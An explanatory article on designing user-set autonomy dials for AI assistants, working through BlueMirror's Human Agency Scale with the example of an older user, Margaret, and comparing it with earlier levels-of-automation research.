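# User-set autonomy levels for AI assistants: turning one preference into permitted actions in each domain

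## What an autonomy dial is and where the idea comes from

An autonomy dial is a setting that a person uses to tell an AI assistant how much it may do without asking. At the low end the assistant waits for instructions, and at the high end it handles things by itself and reports afterwards. The setting matters for assistants that can book, buy, pay and send messages on someone's behalf, because most people would probably want to approve some of those steps but not all. Adjustments for domains such as health, money or entertainment turn the one preference into different permissions in each.

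BlueMirror, a company designing a personal assistant for older people, explains its version of the dial using the example of a woman called Margaret. In the *Executive Summary* (2026) of its Human Agency Scale, Margaret wants medication reminders fully automated and lets the assistant make its own decisions about entertainment. She wants to confirm appointments herself, and she wants only advice about money.

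A single on/off switch can't express these wishes. If it were off, the assistant would need Margaret's permission to remind her to take a pill, which would make the reminder pointless, and if it were on, the assistant could move her savings. A separate switch for each domain would help only partly, because two of her wishes fall between on and off. She wants the assistant to find a slot for an appointment and then wait for her approval, and she wants it to form an opinion about money but do nothing more. A single dial with no adjustments has enough positions, but it sets films and savings to the same level.

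### The terms

The person starts by choosing a *base setting*, here a number from 0.0 to 1.0, which stands for her overall preference. Each domain has a *domain modifier*, an amount that the system adds to the base setting or takes away from it. A domain may also have a *cap*, the highest level that the designer allows there whatever the person has chosen. The result is the *effective level*, the value that applies when the assistant is about to do something:

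effective level = the smaller of (base setting + domain modifier) and the cap, held between 0.0 and 1.0

In BlueMirror's example, a person with a base setting of 0.7 has an effective level of 0.4 in healthcare, because the healthcare modifier is -0.3.

A dial setting of 0.4 doesn't determine what the assistant may do until someone lists the actions it can take without approval at that level. This list is the *permitted action set*. Before taking an action outside the set, the assistant has to send the person an *approval request*, a question about one action or plan. Two products could both display 0.4 and behave quite differently because their designers wrote different lists.

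Margaret wants medication reminders automated and doctor's appointments confirmed, but both belong to healthcare, so both get the same effective level. BlueMirror claims that a scale with domain modifiers can express what she wants, which is true only if the permitted action set also distinguishes between actions within a domain, for instance by allowing reminders at a low level and bookings at a higher one.

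The arithmetic also means that a change made because of one domain affects the others. Suppose Margaret likes the films the assistant has been choosing and raises her base setting from 0.7 to 0.8. Her healthcare level also rises, from 0.4 to 0.5, though her decision had nothing to do with her health. A separate dial for each domain would avoid this, but she would have to set every dial before she had used the assistant in any domain.

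### Capability, permission and involvement

People use the word "autonomy" for several things that the designer of a dial has to keep separate. An assistant's capabilities depend on the skill of its underlying model and on its tools, meaning the software it uses to act on the world. Its permissions determine what it is allowed to do. The user's involvement depends on how often the assistant consults her, shows her its work or lets her take over.

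*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay by Feng and colleagues, treats autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. The essay distinguishes autonomy from capability and from agency, the capacity to carry out intentional actions, which shrinks when an agent has few tools. In one of its examples, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background unwatched has low agency and high autonomy. Another agent has many tools but keeps stopping to ask for feedback, so it has more agency and less autonomy. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action also has low autonomy.

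The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that Morris and colleagues, who proposed a set of "Levels of AGI" in 2023, expect higher levels of autonomy to arrive as capabilities progress. This is partly right, since nobody should delegate a task to a system that does it badly. But a dial with domain modifiers only makes sense on Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy can be set separately from capability. The same assistant has to run at 0.4 in healthcare and at 0.9 in entertainment on the same afternoon, with no change in what its underlying model can do.

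Two assistants can also have the same permissions but involve the user to different degrees. Suppose both may pay any bill under $50, but one sends a note after each payment with a button to undo it, and the other sends a summary once a month. Margaret could catch a wrong payment within minutes with the first assistant, and perhaps weeks later with the second. BlueMirror's scale combines permission and involvement in one setting. Its level at 0.6, for example, covers both acting within pre-approved patterns and notifying the person afterwards. This keeps the setting simple, but a person who wants the same permissions with more notice has no obvious position to choose.

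The assistant's autonomy is different from Margaret's own. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025) points out that an agent's autonomy is mainly its capacity to function independently. The autonomy that people perceive in their own lives is more complicated, and philosophers, psychologists and medical ethicists conceive of it in different ways. So turning the dial down does not automatically give Margaret more autonomy. A woman who has to approve dozens of trivial requests a day may well feel less in charge of her life than one who has delegated those decisions.

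### From undersea vehicles to a software setting

The idea of grading automation in steps comes from work on undersea vehicles. In the 1970s, divers were reaching the limits of depth, and nobody could build a robot that would do one-off underwater jobs on its own, so engineers added modest computer help to remotely steered machines. With one system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an operator could record a routine for taking a nut off a bolt and putting it in a box, start it with a button, and take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

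*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control remotely operated undersea machines at different degrees of automation. Later writers took from it a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level the person does everything, and at the highest the computer decides and acts by itself. At levels in between, the computer suggests an action, waits for approval, or acts and then informs the person. Most positions on a present-day autonomy dial resemble levels on this scale.

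The scale gave researchers an alternative to all-or-nothing automation, though they were slow to adopt it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) still described the traditional approach as binary, with designers assigning each task either to the human or to the machine. Intermediate levels, according to the paper, might keep operators involved enough to know what was going on, and so reduce the trouble people have when they must again take over a process they have stopped following.

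In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the idea by dividing automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This is useful for a dial because Margaret's "advice only" setting for money allows a lot of automation in the early stages and none in the last. Sheridan had doubts about how people were using the original levels, and wrote that they had been "taken more seriously than were expected".

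Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, quotes that remark and goes further. He calls the one-dimensional scale "mind-limiting" because it only represents situations in which more automation must mean less human control, and he proposes treating the two as separate dimensions. The objection applies to every autonomy dial with a single number. An assistant that pays all of Margaret's regular bills, under rules she wrote and with a log she can read, gives her a good deal of both automation and control, and a single number from 0.0 to 1.0 cannot record both. A dial can still be a reasonable way to ask her how often she wants to hear from the assistant, but it is a poor measure of how much control she has.

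Scales of this kind still spread. The best known of them grades driving automation, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites it as evidence that levels can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice where safety is at stake. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the driving levels to AI agents in 2025. ARC borrows its five levels from Feng and colleagues, who named them for the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer), and calls for stricter governance as the level rises.

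In most of this work, an engineer or a risk officer picks the level, not the user. From the late 1990s, researchers on robots and software agents also studied "adjustable autonomy", in which a person or the system itself can change the system's degree of independence while it is running. In 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, popularised the phrase "autonomy slider" for this idea in ordinary software such as code editors, where the user chooses between accepting small suggestions and letting the AI rewrite whole files.

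By February 2026 the dial was a named pattern in interface design. Victor Yocco, a user experience researcher at the software company ServiceNow, describes an "Autonomy Dial" with four settings (Yocco, in *Designing For Agentic AI*). At the lowest setting, the agent only points out opportunities and problems. At the second, it may also draw up plans for the user to review. At the third, it may prepare familiar tasks for the user's final approval. At the highest, it may act alone on pre-approved tasks, such as disputing charges under $50, and notify the user afterwards. Yocco writes that each type of task should ideally have its own setting, so that an email assistant has one dial for scheduling meetings and another for sending messages.

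Yocco argues that without a dial, users who see an agent fail once will abandon it altogether instead of lowering its autonomy. This is plausible, but he offers it as a design judgement and reports no experiment to support it. His pattern also has no base setting from which to calculate other levels, so the user sets each dial herself. BlueMirror adds a formula that turns one overall preference into a level for each domain.

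### The BlueMirror specification

The Human Agency Scale comes from documents by the company BlueMirror about a product for older adults and the people who care for them. BlueMirror describes the documents as "Architecture for personal AI in aging care" and offers extended versions to partners and investors who sign a non-disclosure agreement. Syam Adusumilli, the company's founder, signs some of the longer articles and credits the architecture to the team he leads. The scale runs from 0.0 to 1.0, with six named levels and nine domain modifiers.

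Adusumilli's *The Architecture of Permission* describes seven mechanisms that together determine what the assistant may do, and the scale is only one of them. The scale sets how much the assistant does on its own, while a separate consent mechanism controls whether it may act in a domain at all. A high entertainment level therefore permits nothing if Margaret never agreed to let the assistant act in that domain. There are also eight hard constraints, which are behaviours the system must refuse regardless of anyone's settings.

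These documents are a specification and, in part, a sales pitch. The same article has a section for investors that calls the ethical architecture "the moat." Adusumilli mentions feedback from older adults and caregivers who have worked with the system but cites no study of them. BlueMirror's *The Escalation Hierarchy* refers to an evaluation by someone called Jerome, who seems to be another character, but gives no data from it. Web and news searches found no published trial of the scale and no press coverage of it.

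Margaret appears to be an invented example. Her daughter is Lauren in one article and Elena in BlueMirror's *Executive Summary* (2026) on cognitive capacity and consent. The *Executive Summary* also gives Margaret's healthcare setting as 0.55 and later refers to "her 0.6 autonomy setting". The rules also differ between documents, which matters more. BlueMirror's *Mixed Agency* describes a second scale with five levels, using a retired engineer called James as its example. In that version the system never asks for a higher level, whereas in the summary of the Human Agency Scale it proposes changes openly. Anyone building from these documents will have to choose between them.

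What makes the specification worth working through is that it commits itself to numbers and rules, and anyone can check whether those rules give sensible answers. Whether older people understand the dial, or fare better with it, is something the documents cannot establish. (Researchers at Stanford use the name Human Agency Scale for something else; theirs, as LEAP Wiki's *Human Agency Scale* describes it, measures how much human involvement workers want in a given task.)

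### The household in the worked example

Margaret's household is the worked example from here on. In the version given in BlueMirror's *Executive Summary* (2026), she is seventy-three and lives alone in a condo in Sacramento. Her assistant consists of thirteen agents, specialised programs that each handle an area such as health, purchases or finances. Her brother in Atlanta has permission to approve home maintenance, and her daughter Lauren receives a weekly summary. The calculations use a base setting of 0.7, taken from BlueMirror's healthcare example, because the company's pages give no consistent figure for her.

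The actions come from a Wednesday in April that Adusumilli follows almost hour by hour in *The Company of One*. Comparing them with Margaret's four wishes shows where the wishes give an answer and where they don't.

| Action | Domain | What her wishes imply | What the assistant does in BlueMirror's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move her evening medication reminder by twenty minutes | Health | Unclear: she automated the reminders, but said nothing about changing their timing | Moves it, on the basis of her sleep data |
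| Confirm a visit from the heating technician | Home | Wait for confirmation | Goes ahead after her brother approves; Margaret sees none of it |
| Dispute a $47 duplicate charge from the pharmacy | Money | Advise only | Prepares the documents and leaves the dispute for her to review |
| Place the weekly grocery order with twelve substitutions | Shopping | Nothing | Orders, after asking her about one pasta sauce |

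Only the pharmacy charge is straightforward. The technician's visit satisfies Margaret's wish if a relative's confirmation counts as hers, but she may not have intended that. None of the four wishes covers the grocery order, so some default has to. The assistant in the story relies on her earlier approval of store-brand substitutes as a category.

That same morning, Margaret's cardiologist's office lowers her sodium target from 2,300 to 1,500 milligrams, and the assistant changes tomorrow's meal plan and then next week's grocery order to match. The new order is a purchase, but the reason for it is medical. If shopping has a higher effective autonomy level than healthcare, the assistant may need Margaret's approval if the order counts as healthcare but not if it counts as shopping. The designer has to decide which domain the order belongs to before the dial can settle whether she must approve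 it.

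## Define what each level permits

BlueMirror names six points on its scale and describes the assistant's behaviour at each in one line. A designer can start from these descriptions to write the set of permitted actions for each level. They are general, so it helps to try them on a single task. Suppose Margaret takes a blood pressure tablet every day, and her doctor has already authorised several refills at her usual pharmacy.

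| Level | BlueMirror's description | What the assistant may do about the refill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 Full Manual | Waits for explicit instructions | Places the order if Margaret tells it to |
| 0.2 Informed | Monitors and shows information, without recommending | Tells her that nine tablets are left |
| 0.4 Advisory | Recommends and waits | Suggests reordering today, and orders if she agrees |
| 0.6 Guided Automation | Acts within pre-approved patterns and notifies afterwards | Places the usual order, then tells her |
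| 0.8 Trusted Automation | Handles most decisions and surfaces exceptions only | Orders, accepts a later delivery day, and contacts her only if something goes wrong |
| 1.0 Full Delegation | Handles everything, with periodic summaries | Would run the whole supply and report monthly, but BlueMirror never allows this level in healthcare |

The right-hand column is only one interpretation. "Most decisions" at 0.8 is especially vague, so another designer might let the assistant try a different pharmacy when the usual one is out of stock.

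The task also has to be narrow. Margaret can delegate ordering a refill that a doctor has authorised, because that is a purchase, but renewing a prescription that has run out takes a new medical authorisation, which she can't give. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy approved a pilot in which Doctronic's AI processes renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for medicines that patients already take on prescription. Doctronic needed a regulatory agreement with the state, and physicians oversee the system. No setting Margaret chooses could replace that agreement, so a permission list should have separate entries for ordering and renewing.

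In BlueMirror's own documents, even permission for a simple refill doesn't follow from the autonomy number alone. In *Cognitive Capacity and Consent*, Margaret has an overall setting of 0.6 and the assistant automates her refills. The healthcare modifier of -0.3 would put her at 0.3, where the assistant isn't allowed even to recommend one. Her healthcare setting is 0.55, however, which may be her own override. If that counts as Guided Automation, it explains the automatic refills, but not why she has to confirm appointments, which come under the same healthcare level.

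Listing permissions by type of action solves this, and BlueMirror's escalation rules partly do so. The assistant may order a refill and tell the person by the end of the day, but before moving her to a pharmacy that would save her thirty dollars a month, it must recommend the switch and wait for her answer.

### Values between two levels

BlueMirror sets up the dial by showing a new user concrete descriptions of behaviour instead of numbers, so she presumably starts on one of the named levels. The modifiers then move her off that level. In healthcare, a base setting of 0.8 becomes 0.5, halfway between Advisory and Guided Automation, and a base setting of 0.6 becomes 0.3, halfway between Informed and Advisory. In-between values are therefore normal in healthcare, but BlueMirror's summary of the scale has no rule for them.

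There are at least three ways to handle such a value. The designer can round it down to the last named level, round it to the nearest one, or let the number move a threshold such as a spending limit. For the threshold, suppose the assistant may spend this much on a refill without asking, at any level from 0.4 upwards:

spending limit = $250 × (effective level - 0.4)

The formula gives $0 at 0.4, $37.50 at 0.55, and $50 at 0.6. Fifty dollars is also the limit for pharmacy charges in one of BlueMirror's examples. The table shows what happens at 0.55 to two refills that both fit a pattern Margaret has approved.

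| Rule | What 0.55 becomes | Refill costing $30 | Refill costing $45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round down | 0.4, Advisory | Asks | Asks |
| Round to the nearest level | 0.6, Guided Automation | Orders | Orders |
| Move a spending limit | A limit of $37.50 | Orders | Asks |

So three products could show Margaret the same 0.55 and treat the same two orders in three different ways.

Rounding down makes the assistant err towards asking, which is the safer mistake when it is spending money, but it also means that long stretches of the dial have no effect. Margaret could move from 0.42 to 0.58 without seeing a change, then move another 0.02 and find the assistant placing orders. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 0.7 - 0.3 comes out as 0.39999999999999997, so a program that rounds down would put BlueMirror's standard healthcare example at Informed instead of Advisory. Storing the settings as whole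 numbers (70 - 30 = 40) avoids this error.

Rounding to the nearest level can give the assistant permissions meant for a higher number. It also needs a rule for ties, which will be common with a healthcare modifier of -0.3. BlueMirror rules out an effective level of 1.0 for healthcare. A value of 0.95 satisfies that rule but rounds up to Full Delegation, so the program has to apply the cap again after rounding.

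A moving threshold uses every value on the dial, but it only works for actions that have a quantity, and there is no obvious way to apply one to a reminder. Margaret also can't tell what 0.55 means unless the screen shows her the $37.50. Most assistants should probably round down to named levels and let the person enter any spending limit separately, in dollars.

### The nesting condition

Whichever rule the designer picks, raising the dial should never take a permission away. If P(x) stands for the permitted action set at effective level x, the *nesting condition* is:

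if a ≤ b, then P(a) ⊆ P(b)

Every action the assistant may take without approval at one level is also permitted without approval at higher levels. This nesting matters most when Margaret is worried and turns the dial down, because without it, turning the dial down could give the assistant a new permission. Both kinds of rounding preserve nesting, and so does a spending limit that never falls as the level rises.

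BlueMirror's lower levels appear to build on one another. Informed adds monitoring to Full Manual, Advisory adds recommendations, and Guided Automation adds pre-approved patterns. For anything outside those patterns, the assistant can presumably still make recommendations and wait for the user, though the description doesn't say so.

The step from 0.6 to 0.8 is less certain to preserve existing permissions, because "most decisions" may not include every pattern that Margaret has approved. Suppose she has approved automatic refills of a sleeping pill, but the list for 0.8 makes all sleeping pills exceptions. When she raises the dial to get fewer questions, the assistant starts asking her about an order it used to place by itself. The designer can prevent this by copying the list for 0.6 and adding to it to create the list for 0.8.

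Nobody should ever reach Full Delegation (1.0) in healthcare, so a programmer might leave its list of permitted actions empty. If a bug then lets someone reach that level, the assistant loses every permission and prescription refills stop. Copying the list for the highest allowed level to every level above it is safer.

The assistant notifies the user less as the autonomy level rises. At 0.6 it reports each action afterwards, at 0.8 it reports only exceptions, and at 1.0 it sends summaries. If the designer stores "order the refill and tell her" as a single item, that item appears at 0.6 but not at 0.8, which breaks the condition that each level must permit everything the level below it permits. It is better to store "order the refill" as a permission and "tell her the same day" as a duty, so that permissions can grow while duties shrink. A program can check the permissions before release,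 but somebody still has to decide how far the duties may shrink.

### Two other scales

BlueMirror's other scale, which it explains through the retired engineer James, has five levels of delegation, named rather than numbered. At FULL_HUMAN, the assistant presents information and options, and nothing happens until James says so. At ADVISED, it recommends one course of action, and he confirms or rejects it. At BOUNDED_DELEGATION, it acts within rules he has written, such as paying recurring bills below $200 and asking about anything above. At LEARNED_DELEGATION, it infers the rules from his behaviour. After six months of watching him buy groceries, it knows his weekly staples and the coffee brand he insists on, and it submits the order itself. At TRUSTED_DELEGATION, it runs the whole domain, and he reviews the results when he chooses.

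The two scales match only roughly. FULL_HUMAN is closer to Informed than to Full Manual, since the assistant still brings things to James's attention. ADVISED corresponds to Advisory, and BOUNDED_DELEGATION to Guided Automation. LEARNED_DELEGATION has no clear counterpart among the six levels, because it is distinguished by where the rules come from rather than by how much the assistant may do.

That difference breaks the nesting condition. Suppose James's rule covers a $180 insurance premium due once a year. At BOUNDED_DELEGATION the assistant may pay it. BlueMirror states that at LEARNED_DELEGATION "The person does not set explicit rules". If James moves bill payment up to that level, the assistant may have no pattern to act on because it has never seen him pay that premium. The higher level could also permit too much. If James had approved five $300 contractor bills in a row, the assistant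 might infer that it can pay the next one, although his $200 rule was meant to stop that. The higher level should keep his written rules, including the prohibitions, and let the assistant learn only where they don't apply.

Feng and colleagues approach the matter from the user's side. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, each of the five levels is a role for the user, and what changes from one to the next is the control she has:

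- An operator does the planning herself. The agent helps when she asks, or suggests something and waits for her approval.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. She can edit what it produces and take over at any moment.
- A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. She can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password, or wants her to sign off on a consequential action. She can say beforehand which actions need approval.
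- An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. She can't change what the agent is doing.

For the refill, a collaborator could correct the pharmacy's order form herself, while a consultant would have to tell the agent what was wrong and wait for a new version. The scale shows that a person can lose controls as the level rises, as well as being asked less often, which BlueMirror's numbers tend to obscure. The top of the scale fits a household assistant badly, though, because an observer can't say "I decide this time." BlueMirror lets James say this at any level, including TRUSTED_DELEGATION. That option seems essential for Margaret's medication, so even the highest position on her dial should leave her closer to an approver who is rarely needed than to an observer.

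### Whether autonomy is one quantity

All of these scales assume that autonomy increases along a line. Shneiderman's objection to that assumption has older and more detailed versions.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes four stages, from acquiring information to carrying out an action, and lets the designer automate each to a different extent. *AI as Design Material*, a set of lecture slides on interaction design by Mutlu, applies this idea to Google Maps, treating the app's automation as four separate settings rather than one. The app does nearly all the gathering and analysis of traffic data, suggests a route but leaves the choice to the driver, and does none of the driving.

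One refill assistant might count Margaret's tablets through a sensor in the pill box and predict the day she'll run out, but be unable to order anything. Another might not track her tablets at all and place an order on the first of each month. The sensor assistant is more automated in the early stages and the calendar assistant in the last one. The question of which has more autonomy doesn't seem to have an answer, and a dial that gave one a 0.4 and the other a 0.6 would hide that.

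Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, divides autonomy differently, into abstraction, authority and aggregation (of resources). He was writing for the US Air Force about uncrewed aircraft, but his examples come from office life. A subordinate has more autonomy in abstraction if you can give a broader instruction, such as "Get me to LAX on Monday" instead of a list of flight preferences. They have more in authority if they needn't submit each decision for approval, and more in aggregation if they may make $5,000 decisions when a colleague has to ask about anything over $100.

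Two of the three can change in opposite directions. Margaret might replace "reorder this tablet" with the much broader "keep me supplied with everything I take" while cutting the spending limit from $50 to $20. Miller's rule is that automation increases when any of the three increases, but it doesn't settle cases where one increases and another decreases.

Miller lists seven categories of authority: full, inform, override, approval, recommend, monitor and none. Under "inform", the subordinate acts and reports, and the supervisor can't reverse the action. Under "override", the subordinate goes ahead, perhaps after an agreed delay, unless the supervisor steps in. BlueMirror's 0.6 "notifies afterwards", which could mean either. For a refill, the user might get the message two hours before the pharmacy starts on the order under "override", but only after the courier has left under "inform".

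The harshest criticism of autonomy levels comes from the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. A task force of the board reviewed many studies of autonomy levels that the department had paid for. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the task force calls the studies "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process" and even counter-productive. It argues that levels focus designers on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together, and wrongly suggest that a vehicle can operate at one level for an entire mission. The board's briefing slides recommend that the department "Abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy" and work out which functions to give to the person and which to the computer, a split that may change with the phase of the mission.

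A refill has phases too, which are noticing that the tablets are running low, deciding when to reorder, placing the order and paying for it. Margaret may well want an assistant to tell her when she is running low but not to pay for the order. The objection seems right as an argument against building an assistant around one number.

Miller's argument is less convincing as a reason not to show the user a single number. A simple control can set a more detailed policy, as it does in Miller's own system, Playbook. An operator gives one command, such as flying over a target, and the software breaks it into smaller tasks, each of which can have its own level of authority. In one of Miller's examples, the automation needs approval to launch an aircraft, has full authority to fly it to the target, and may only make recommendations about taking the photograph. Policy can also fix some of these levels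 in advance, so that releasing a weapon always requires a human's approval.

A dial can work the same way. Each position then stands for a column of settings that the designer has filled in beforehand, as in this example for the refill:

| Part of the task | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the tablets | Act | Act | Act | Act |
| Suggest a day to reorder | Only if told | Act | Act | Act |
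| Place the usual order | Only if told | Ask | Act | Act |
| Accept a later delivery day | Only if told | Ask | Ask | Act |
| Move to another pharmacy | Only if told | Ask | Ask | Ask |

In each row, the assistant's freedom stays the same or grows as the autonomy level rises, so the nesting condition holds for each part of the task separately. The last row never goes beyond "Ask", which matches BlueMirror's rule about switching pharmacies.

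However, the dial offers only the combinations that the designer put in the columns. Margaret might want the calendar assistant, which orders on the first of the month without counting anything, but no position on the dial offers it. She therefore needs to be able to change single entries, and BlueMirror lets people adjust the rules for one type of action or one provider. After a few such changes, "0.6" no longer describes her settings well, so the screen should show the exceptions next to the number to keep her from trusting an inaccurate label.

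### What happens to people as automation increases

Designers also need to know whether some steps on the scale carry more risk than others. The best-known attempt to pool the evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. It covers 18 experiments, from fields such as aviation and process control, in which people did the same task with different degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment twice, by degree of automation and by how well people performed. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which runs from -1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order), and averaged it across experiments.

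While the automation worked, more automation was associated with better performance (average tau 0.51, 16 studies). When it failed and people had to take over manually, more automation was associated with worse performance (-0.34, nine studies). People's awareness of the situation also tended to decline with more automation (-0.29), though results varied between studies. Self-reported workload fell slightly on average, but rose sharply in two of the twelve studies that measured it. The researchers found no intermediate level that gave the benefits without the drawbacks, and they warn against assuming that medium automation is best.

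The trade-off was much steeper in the six experiments that compared automation that only gathers and analyses information with automation that also helps choose the action. In these experiments, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and -0.90 for taking over after a breakdown. The second figure should be read cautiously because it appears to rest on only two of the six.

On BlueMirror's scale, that boundary lies between Informed (0.2) and Advisory (0.4). At 0.2, Margaret looks at the tablet count and decides when to reorder, while at 0.4 she only answers yes or no. If the assistant fails after a year at 0.4, she may not know how many tablets she has or how to reach the pharmacy. A designer could overlook this risk because Margaret still approves everything at 0.4, and would naturally worry more about the step to 0.6, where the assistant starts placing orders by itself.

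The researchers only ranked degrees of automation, and doubted that anyone could measure them on a scale with equal steps. BlueMirror's subtraction of 0.3 for healthcare assumes equal steps. It can still serve as a rule for looking up a lower level, but the difference between 0.2 and 0.4 needn't equal the difference between 0.6 and 0.8 in risk, or in anything else.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to a household. Students were the participants in all but four of the experiments, and Jamieson and Skraaning accept that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Margaret also has days to sort out a missed refill, whereas a pilot may have seconds. Johnson (2025) still cites the results as showing a clear trade-off. The precaution is easy to take in any case, since each message about a refill can include the tablet count and the pharmacy's phone number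 from level 0.4 upwards.

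## Adjust the level for each domain

With b as the base setting, m as the domain modifier and c as the cap, the effective level e in a domain is:

e = max(0, min(b + m, c))

A domain with no special cap has c = 1.0. BlueMirror gives values for four of its nine modifiers. The table applies these four to a low, a medium and the highest base setting, and rounds each result down to a named level.

| Domain | Modifier | Base 0.4 | Base 0.7 | Base 1.0 |
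|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | -0.3 | 0.1 (Full Manual) | 0.4 (Advisory) | 0.7 (Guided Automation) |
| Legal | -0.4 | 0.0 (Full Manual) | 0.3 (Informed) | 0.6 (Guided Automation) |
| Financial | -0.2 | 0.2 (Informed) | 0.5 (Advisory) | 0.8 (Trusted Automation) |
| Entertainment | +0.2 | 0.6 (Guided Automation) | 0.9 (Trusted Automation) | 1.0 (Full Delegation) |

The results for 0.7 look reasonable and roughly match figures BlueMirror gives elsewhere. *The Financial Concierge* puts the money agent at 0.5, and *The Thirteen* puts the legal agent at 0.25. The problems occur at the two ends of the scale.

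Anyone with a base setting of 0.4 or below gets Full Manual (0.0) in legal matters, and at 0.4 healthcare also rounds down to it. But a user who chooses 0.4, the Advisory level, has asked for recommendations. In law and medicine, that user instead gets an assistant that waits for instructions, and so doesn't monitor their blood pressure or warn them about a deadline. In one of BlueMirror's stories, the legal agent is already dealing with a problem in Margaret's Medicare paperwork that she doesn't know about. At 0.0, she would have to discover the problem herself before she could ask for help. Subtracting 0.4 is a sensible way to stop an assistant from acting in legal matters, but it also stops the assistant from volunteering information. A floor of 0.2 in both domains, which the user could switch off, would fix this.

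The entertainment modifier has the opposite fault. It adds 0.2 to the base setting, so someone who chose 0.4, where the assistant recommends and waits, gets 0.6, where it acts first and notifies her afterwards. Even a base setting of 0.0 becomes 0.2, though a person who chooses zero presumably means zero everywhere. A positive modifier gives the assistant more freedom than the person chose, which seems wrong for a default.

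### Caps and overrides

BlueMirror bans an effective level of 1.0 in both healthcare and finance. The ban matters only when a person overrides the default modifiers, which BlueMirror permits, because under the defaults even the highest base setting gives only 0.7 in healthcare and 0.8 in finance. Its example of an override is someone who wants 0.8 in healthcare after two years of experience.

The ban doesn't mention legal matters, although they have the most restrictive modifier. Unless another rule prevents it, a user could override the legal level to 1.0, and even without an override, a base setting of 1.0 produces Guided Automation for legal matters. This conflicts with BlueMirror's other scheme, which requires explicit approval before the assistant signs a legal document or sends a legal communication. Capping the legal level at 0.4 would remove the conflict.

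The designer also has to decide what an override stores. Suppose Margaret has a base setting of 0.7 and sets healthcare to 0.8. If the system saves the value 0.8, healthcare stays there even when she later lowers her base setting to 0.4. If it saves a new modifier of +0.1, healthcare falls to 0.5, but raising the base setting could push healthcare above the 0.8 she chose. Saving both, with 0.8 as a personal cap, lets healthcare fall with the base setting but keeps it from rising above 0.8. When she lowers the base setting, the screen should still list the domains that will change, since she may only have been annoyed about a purchase.

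BlueMirror doesn't explain why it uses -0.3 rather than -0.2. Adusumilli writes that the framework's ethical choices "represent the team's best judgment", informed by law, clinical expertise and user feedback, and are subject to revision. Other designers should treat the modifiers as starting values. There are also too few modifiers for the assistant's thirteen domains, so at least four domains must share one or have none.

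### One modifier for all of healthcare

Healthcare is the clearest example of a domain where a single modifier can't set the right level for every task. BlueMirror's *The Health Concierge* divides the health agent into six parts and gives each its own autonomy level. The last column of this table shows the base setting a person would need to reach each level with a modifier of -0.3.

| Part of the health agent | Its level | Base setting needed |
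|---|---|---|
| Medication management | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| Vital signs | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| Symptom monitoring | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Exercise monitoring | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Appointments | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Moves between care settings, such as hospital to home | 0.25 | 0.55 |

No one can choose a base setting of 1.05, and Margaret's automated medication reminders would need an even higher one. They belong at 0.8, because at 0.6 the assistant would have to notify her afterwards that it had reminded her, and a healthcare level of 0.8 requires a base setting of 1.1. Reminders therefore need their own rule, an exception that applies whatever the healthcare level is. The exception can also cover changes of timing. BlueMirror's escalation rules already let the assistant time reminders without telling her, which would allow the twenty-minute change to her evening reminder.

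BlueMirror's levels within healthcare range from 0.25 to 0.75, a span of 0.5. Its four published modifiers span 0.6, from law to entertainment, so two healthcare tasks can differ almost as much as a legal task and an entertainment task.

BlueMirror explains the differences in terms of particular actions. Margaret can ignore a reminder, so a badly timed one does little harm. Rescheduling an appointment may delay it by six weeks, which means moving the lab work too, so the assistant waits for her to confirm. Medication errors are a known danger when a patient goes home from hospital, so a person must approve every step.

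Even "reschedule an appointment" may be too broad for one rule. BlueMirror's description of the health agent requires confirmation before rescheduling, but the escalation rules let the assistant reschedule after the provider makes a change and tell Margaret by the end of the day. The two are compatible if the rule distinguishes appointments the clinic has already cancelled from those the assistant proposes to move.

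### Four designs

The final column shows what the modifiers produce at a base setting of 0.7. BlueMirror's other scheme, the one with James, gives each domain a default instead of using modifiers. James can change one domain's default without affecting the rest.

| Domain | Default in the scheme for James | BlueMirror's reason | With modifiers, at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | ADVISED, but BOUNDED_DELEGATION for routine monitoring | Irreversible consequences and clinical judgment | 0.4, Advisory |
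| Finance | BOUNDED_DELEGATION | Mostly routine, and reversible within limits | 0.5, Advisory |
| Legal | FULL_HUMAN | Often irreversible, and binding | 0.3, Informed |
| Social | LEARNED_DELEGATION | Individual preferences that change slowly | No published modifier |
| Entertainment | TRUSTED_DELEGATION | Low stakes, and preferences that are easy to infer | 0.9, Trusted Automation |

The schemes roughly agree about healthcare, law and entertainment but not about money. James lets the assistant pay recurring bills below $200, so it would pay a $120 electricity bill. For Margaret, it would recommend paying the bill and wait, because 0.5 on her dial is rounded down to Advisory. She could raise her base setting to 0.8 to get the bill paid, but that would also give the assistant more autonomy in every other domain.

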